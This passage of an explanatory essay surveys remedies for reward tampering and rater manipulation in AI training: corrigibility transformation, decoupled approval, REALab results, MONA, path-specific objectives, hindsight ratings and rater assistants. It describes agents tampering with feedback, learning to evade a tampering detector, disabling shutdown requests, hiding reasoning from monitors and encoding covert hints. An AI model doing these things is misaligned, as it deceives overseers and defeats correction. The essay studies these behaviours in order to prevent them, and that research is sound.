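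The second version's guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The second is that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the later reward functions themselves. The drawback of this version is that the agent won't protect a good reward function from accidental changes or prepare for a correction it could have foreseen.

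Freezing the scorer within a round of RLHF resembles the version that ignores changes, since outputs get no credit for their effect on the next scorer. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the comparison some support by treating frozen preference models and current-reward-function optimization as the same kind of intervention. It is still only an analogy, because the agent in the theory plans many steps ahead, while preference training usually scores one answer at a time. Even when the scorer is frozen within a round, outputs can still affect later scorers through labels.

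Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tackles the first version's resistance to correction. The method gives the agent an option to refuse updates at no cost. It then rewards each action with the value the action would have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus b for accepting. In Hudson's example, an agent walks to a target past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the direct route disables such requests. With some invented values, the rewards look like this:

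| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10 + b |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9 + b |

Pressing the button now only wastes time, so the agent goes directly to the target and accepts a shutdown if one comes. The method assumes that interfering with updates always has at least a small downside for the agent. Hudson tested it on language models only through prompts. The prompts greatly reduced how often models obscured their written reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. We don't yet know whether training with such rewards would have the same effect. The method also makes an agent accept bad updates as readily as good ones, so it can't help if the labels behind an update are wrong.

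### Feedback from a world the policy hasn't touched

A counterfactual reward function is the one that people would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. The agent acts in the real world but earns rewards from this hypothetical function. Its actions can't change what would have happened under the safe policy, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, as defined earlier. In the grid world, Everitt and colleagues use a safe policy of walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the reward function, so it collects diamonds.

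To make that prediction, the agent needs a causal model of how people give feedback, and the model has to hold in both the real and the hypothetical world. The calculations can require a lot of compute. The agent may also ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. It still has an incentive to gather information about the hypothetical function, which could lead it to pester the user for answers or even coerce them.

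The nearest equivalent in preference training is to train the scorer only on outputs from a fixed reference policy. Raters never see the new policy's outputs, so those outputs can't affect the labels or the rater's state. This too is an analogy, because the theoretical agent has to predict what people would say in a world it never visits, while developers can create that world by showing raters only reference outputs.

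The equivalent also has a weakness that the theory leaves out. A counterfactual reward function should give a meaningful score to anything the agent does, but a reward model becomes unreliable as the policy's outputs move away from the data the reward model was trained on. In the running example, more labels on reference outputs would improve the comparison of A with B but would do little to improve the scoring of answer C, which has an invented source, because the reference policy rarely writes such answers.

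### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, let the agent's actions affect the feedback but stop the agent from benefiting. At each step, the policy independently samples two actions. The agent carries out the first, a, and a supervisor judges the second, k, which is called the query. The supervisor's approval is supposed to cover the long-term consequences of an action, so the algorithm counts no later rewards. It then adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

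θ ← θ + α · (observed approval of k) · ∇ log π(k | s)

where s is the current state and α sets the size of the step. The update makes k more likely if its observed approval is high. It does nothing directly to a.

Suppose that carrying out a distorts the feedback by an amount c, which may depend on a but is the same whichever action the supervisor judges. The observed approval is then d(k) + c, where d(k) is the true approval. Because the policy samples a and k independently, the average update splits into two parts:

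E[(d(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[d(k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last factor is zero. It equals the sum over all actions of π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s), which is the sum of ∇π(k | s). These gradients cancel because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, the update is therefore the same as it would be with undistorted feedback.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or tamper. Working deserves an approval of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to any approval recorded at that step.

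| What the supervisor judges | Average feedback on working | Average feedback on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent carries out | 1 | 10 |
| A separately sampled action | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In the first row, training favors tampering. In the second row, tampering raises both averages by 5, so working still averages 1 point more than tampering. A single update can still favor tampering, because the extra 10 points go to whichever action the supervisor happens to judge, but these errors cancel over many updates.

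### The REALab results

The team tested the method in *REALab*, a simulated 3D environment that stores feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the current reward or approval, and the agent can change it by pushing or carrying a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and can then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

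| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
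| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients did no worse than that agent. But the largest drop, from 78% to 18%, came before decoupling, when the team replaced rewards with approval and stopped counting later feedback. Agents trained this way didn't go looking for the blocks but still tampered when they came across them.

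Penalizing an agent when a detector flags tampering can teach the agent to evade the detector. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval signal was far better than people could provide. It came from a network that had learned the task with access to the true rewards, and training took roughly 100 million steps. A human supervisor would have to predict the consequences of actions the agent never carries out, which may be harder than judging what it did.

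### Why persuasion doesn't cancel

The proof requires that the distortion be independent of the query. Suppose a language model sends one answer to a user and a separately sampled one to a rater. If the rater has to read the second answer to judge it, and it persuades them, the distortion depends on the query and becomes c(k). The extra part of the average update is then

E[c(k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = ∇E[c(k)]

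which is the direction that increases the average distortion fastest. Training therefore reinforces answers for misleading their own raters, just as it would without decoupling.

In the running example, answer C scored −1.39 when raters recognized that its source was invented and +1.39 when it persuaded them. C gains these 2.78 points whenever it persuades the rater judging it, whatever the policy sent to the user. Decoupling, like pairwise comparison, would cancel the effect of a good mood that raises every score equally, but it would not cancel the effect of a new taste for flattery.

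Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own scores "self-aggrandizing" and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method could still work if such actions are rare enough. This seems less promising for text, because a persuasive answer may be rare at first but earns extra approval each time a rater judges it, so training makes it more common.

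In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues tested a scheme related to decoupled approval on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It did not learn to do this when each step received only its own reward.

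The team then changed how it rewarded the first step. It passed the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the result as approval. The hints came back, because the frozen copy's decisions also responded to tone. Using a separate, frozen copy had removed any incentive for the model to coordinate with its later self, but the rewritten text could still affect the reward through the copy's decision. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, not on its results. The drawback is that the model won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder.

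### Path-specific objectives

Path-specific objectives are meant to withhold credit for some of an action's effects while keeping it for the others. Designers first choose a part of the world that the agent shouldn't use as a means to an end, such as a person's political beliefs. For each action, the agent then earns the reward it would have earned if that part had developed as it would under a default action. Written out, the objective is

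U(a, Z under the default action)

where U is the total reward, a is the action and Z is the protected part. The real action still affects everything else, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If Z is the person's position, pushing them adds no reward, so the agent takes the long path. It will still take the short path if the person falls in for some other reason, because it is trained to ignore only its own effect on the person.

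For preference training, Z could be the rater's belief that a source supports the answer. In the earlier example, raters approved of the hedged answer A 40% of the time and of the confident answer B 60% of the time. Approval of a confident answer rose to 80% if they believed that a source supported it, as they did with C, which cites an invented source. If the default is A, which cites nothing, the objective scores C at 60%, because it leaves out the approval C gains from raters' belief in its source. C loses its advantage over B, but both still beat A, because raters' liking for confidence isn't part of Z. An honest answer with a real source would also get only 60%. To reward real sources but not invented ones, developers would have to tell the two apart, and a rater who could do that wouldn't be fooled by C.

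The calculation also requires an estimate of how a rater would judge C with the beliefs of someone who had read A. No experiment can put one person in both conditions. The paper notes that, in general, experiments alone can't identify such effects beyond a single step. Developers therefore need a causal model or simulator of the rater, or assumptions that take its place. They could instead use a fixed value, such as the rater's beliefs before reading anything, but they would still have to predict how a person with those beliefs would score each answer.

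Even a perfect path-specific objective may not keep the rater's state from changing. The paper tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where reading changes users' interests. These interests changed more slowly than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But they still changed, and even choosing articles at random changed them somewhat. Ward and colleagues contrast this method with penalizing any change in people's preferences, which could give a system an incentive to stop users from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives it no incentive to encourage or prevent them.

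### Showing raters what happens next

Raters often have to guess whether an answer will turn out to be useful, and the answer can make them too optimistic. To weaken this influence, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. For example, a shopping assistant might say that a television has 8K resolution. A simulated customer buys the television, and the evaluator learns whether the claim was true before rating the conversation.

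The team trained language models on 10,000 comparisons, using a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to simulate the customers, the outcomes and the evaluators. They then ran an experiment in which they gave 200 people a requirement for a purchase and had them chat with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Both versions were trained with DPO, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the outcome.

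| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Objective value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two models before they knew the outcome, so developers could hardly have used immediate ratings to tell which one gave better advice.

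The method assumes that the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that a false claim about resolution can't change the simulated television. The evaluator still sees the conversation, so the answer can still influence the rating, though less. The experiment used products with known features. It would be much harder to simulate the results of, say, medical or political advice.

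Farquhar and colleagues' more basic objection is that ratings based on outcomes reward any strategy that produces a good outcome, including strategies that no one understands. They cite the return of the hidden hints in the loan task as an example. They would rather have overseers judge in advance and deal with misleading answers by other means. The two papers address different failures. Hindsight seems the better choice for a single answer whose claims someone can check, as in the running example, but it is riskier when a model takes many steps and could manipulate the outcome.

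### Giving raters an assistant

Another AI system can help raters by pointing out errors or attempts at manipulation. This is one form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check alone. Ward and colleagues point out that the path from the model's behavior through the rater to the feedback stays open. The assistant also adds a second path:

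output → assistant's advice → rater's judgment → label

Training can now reward the model for misleading the assistant as well as the rater. If the assistant reads the model's internal activity instead of its answers, training could favor activity that is hard to interpret. The two systems might also cooperate to mislead the rater.

An assistant can still make the path much harder to exploit. Suppose that it checks sources and warns raters about some of the invented ones. Raters pick C over A 20% of the time with a warning and 80% without one. If developers train the scorer on these choices and then train a new policy from the original starting point with β = 0.25, C becomes this common:

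| Share of invented sources the assistant catches | C beats A | C's share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 54% |
| 25% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 75% | 35% | 0.04% |
| All | 20% | 0.002% |

Even an assistant that misses three-quarters of the invented sources reduces C's share to about a tenth of what it was. But the catch rate may fall during training. If the policy sometimes writes a version of C that the assistant misses, that version wins 80% of its comparisons, and training favors it over the versions that the assistant catches. Developers would have to keep testing the assistant on the policy's newest outputs. The assistant's mistakes can also end up in the ratings, since people often adopt a model's suggested labels.

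### Losing people's corrections

Keeping raters away from the policy's outputs protects their judgment but prevents training from using it to evaluate those outputs. In the running example, the better choice depends on whether the frozen scorer or the raters are more easily fooled by C. The table uses the same assumptions as the previous one.

| Frozen scorer's view of C | C's share with the frozen scorer | After new labels, if raters see through C | After new labels, if C persuades them |
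|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates it (score 1.5) | 65% | 0.002% | 54% |
| Rates it equal to A (score 0) | 0.5% | 0.002% | 54% |

In the top row, new labels help a great deal if raters see through C and do little harm if they don't. In the bottom row, new labels can help only a little and can do a lot of harm. We know more from experiments about the gains than the losses, because the labels in studies such as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* came from a fixed model whose standards the policy could not change.

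The remedies differ in how much correction they allow:

| Remedy | What it removes or withholds | Can people correct the scorer's view of a new kind of answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the scorer within each round | Credit for effects on later scorers | Yes, at the next update |
| Label only the reference policy's outputs | Arrows from new outputs to raters and labels | Only if the reference policy also writes such answers |
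| Decoupled approval | Credit for distortions that affect all judgments equally | Yes |
| Path-specific objective | Credit for effects through chosen beliefs | Partly, because true information that works through those beliefs doesn't count either |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | Part of the answer's influence on the rater's expectations | Yes, if the simulation is accurate |
| Assistant for raters | Nothing | Yes, and more accurately if the advice is good |

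Developers could also recruit new raters for each round. People would still judge the newest answers, but the model's earlier outputs would no longer influence the raters. Developers would lose the raters' experience, which Anthropic valued enough to keep working with a small group of its best crowdworkers. New raters would also be no harder to persuade with the answer they are rating, so developers would still need an assistant, simulated outcomes or some other way to check the answer's claims.
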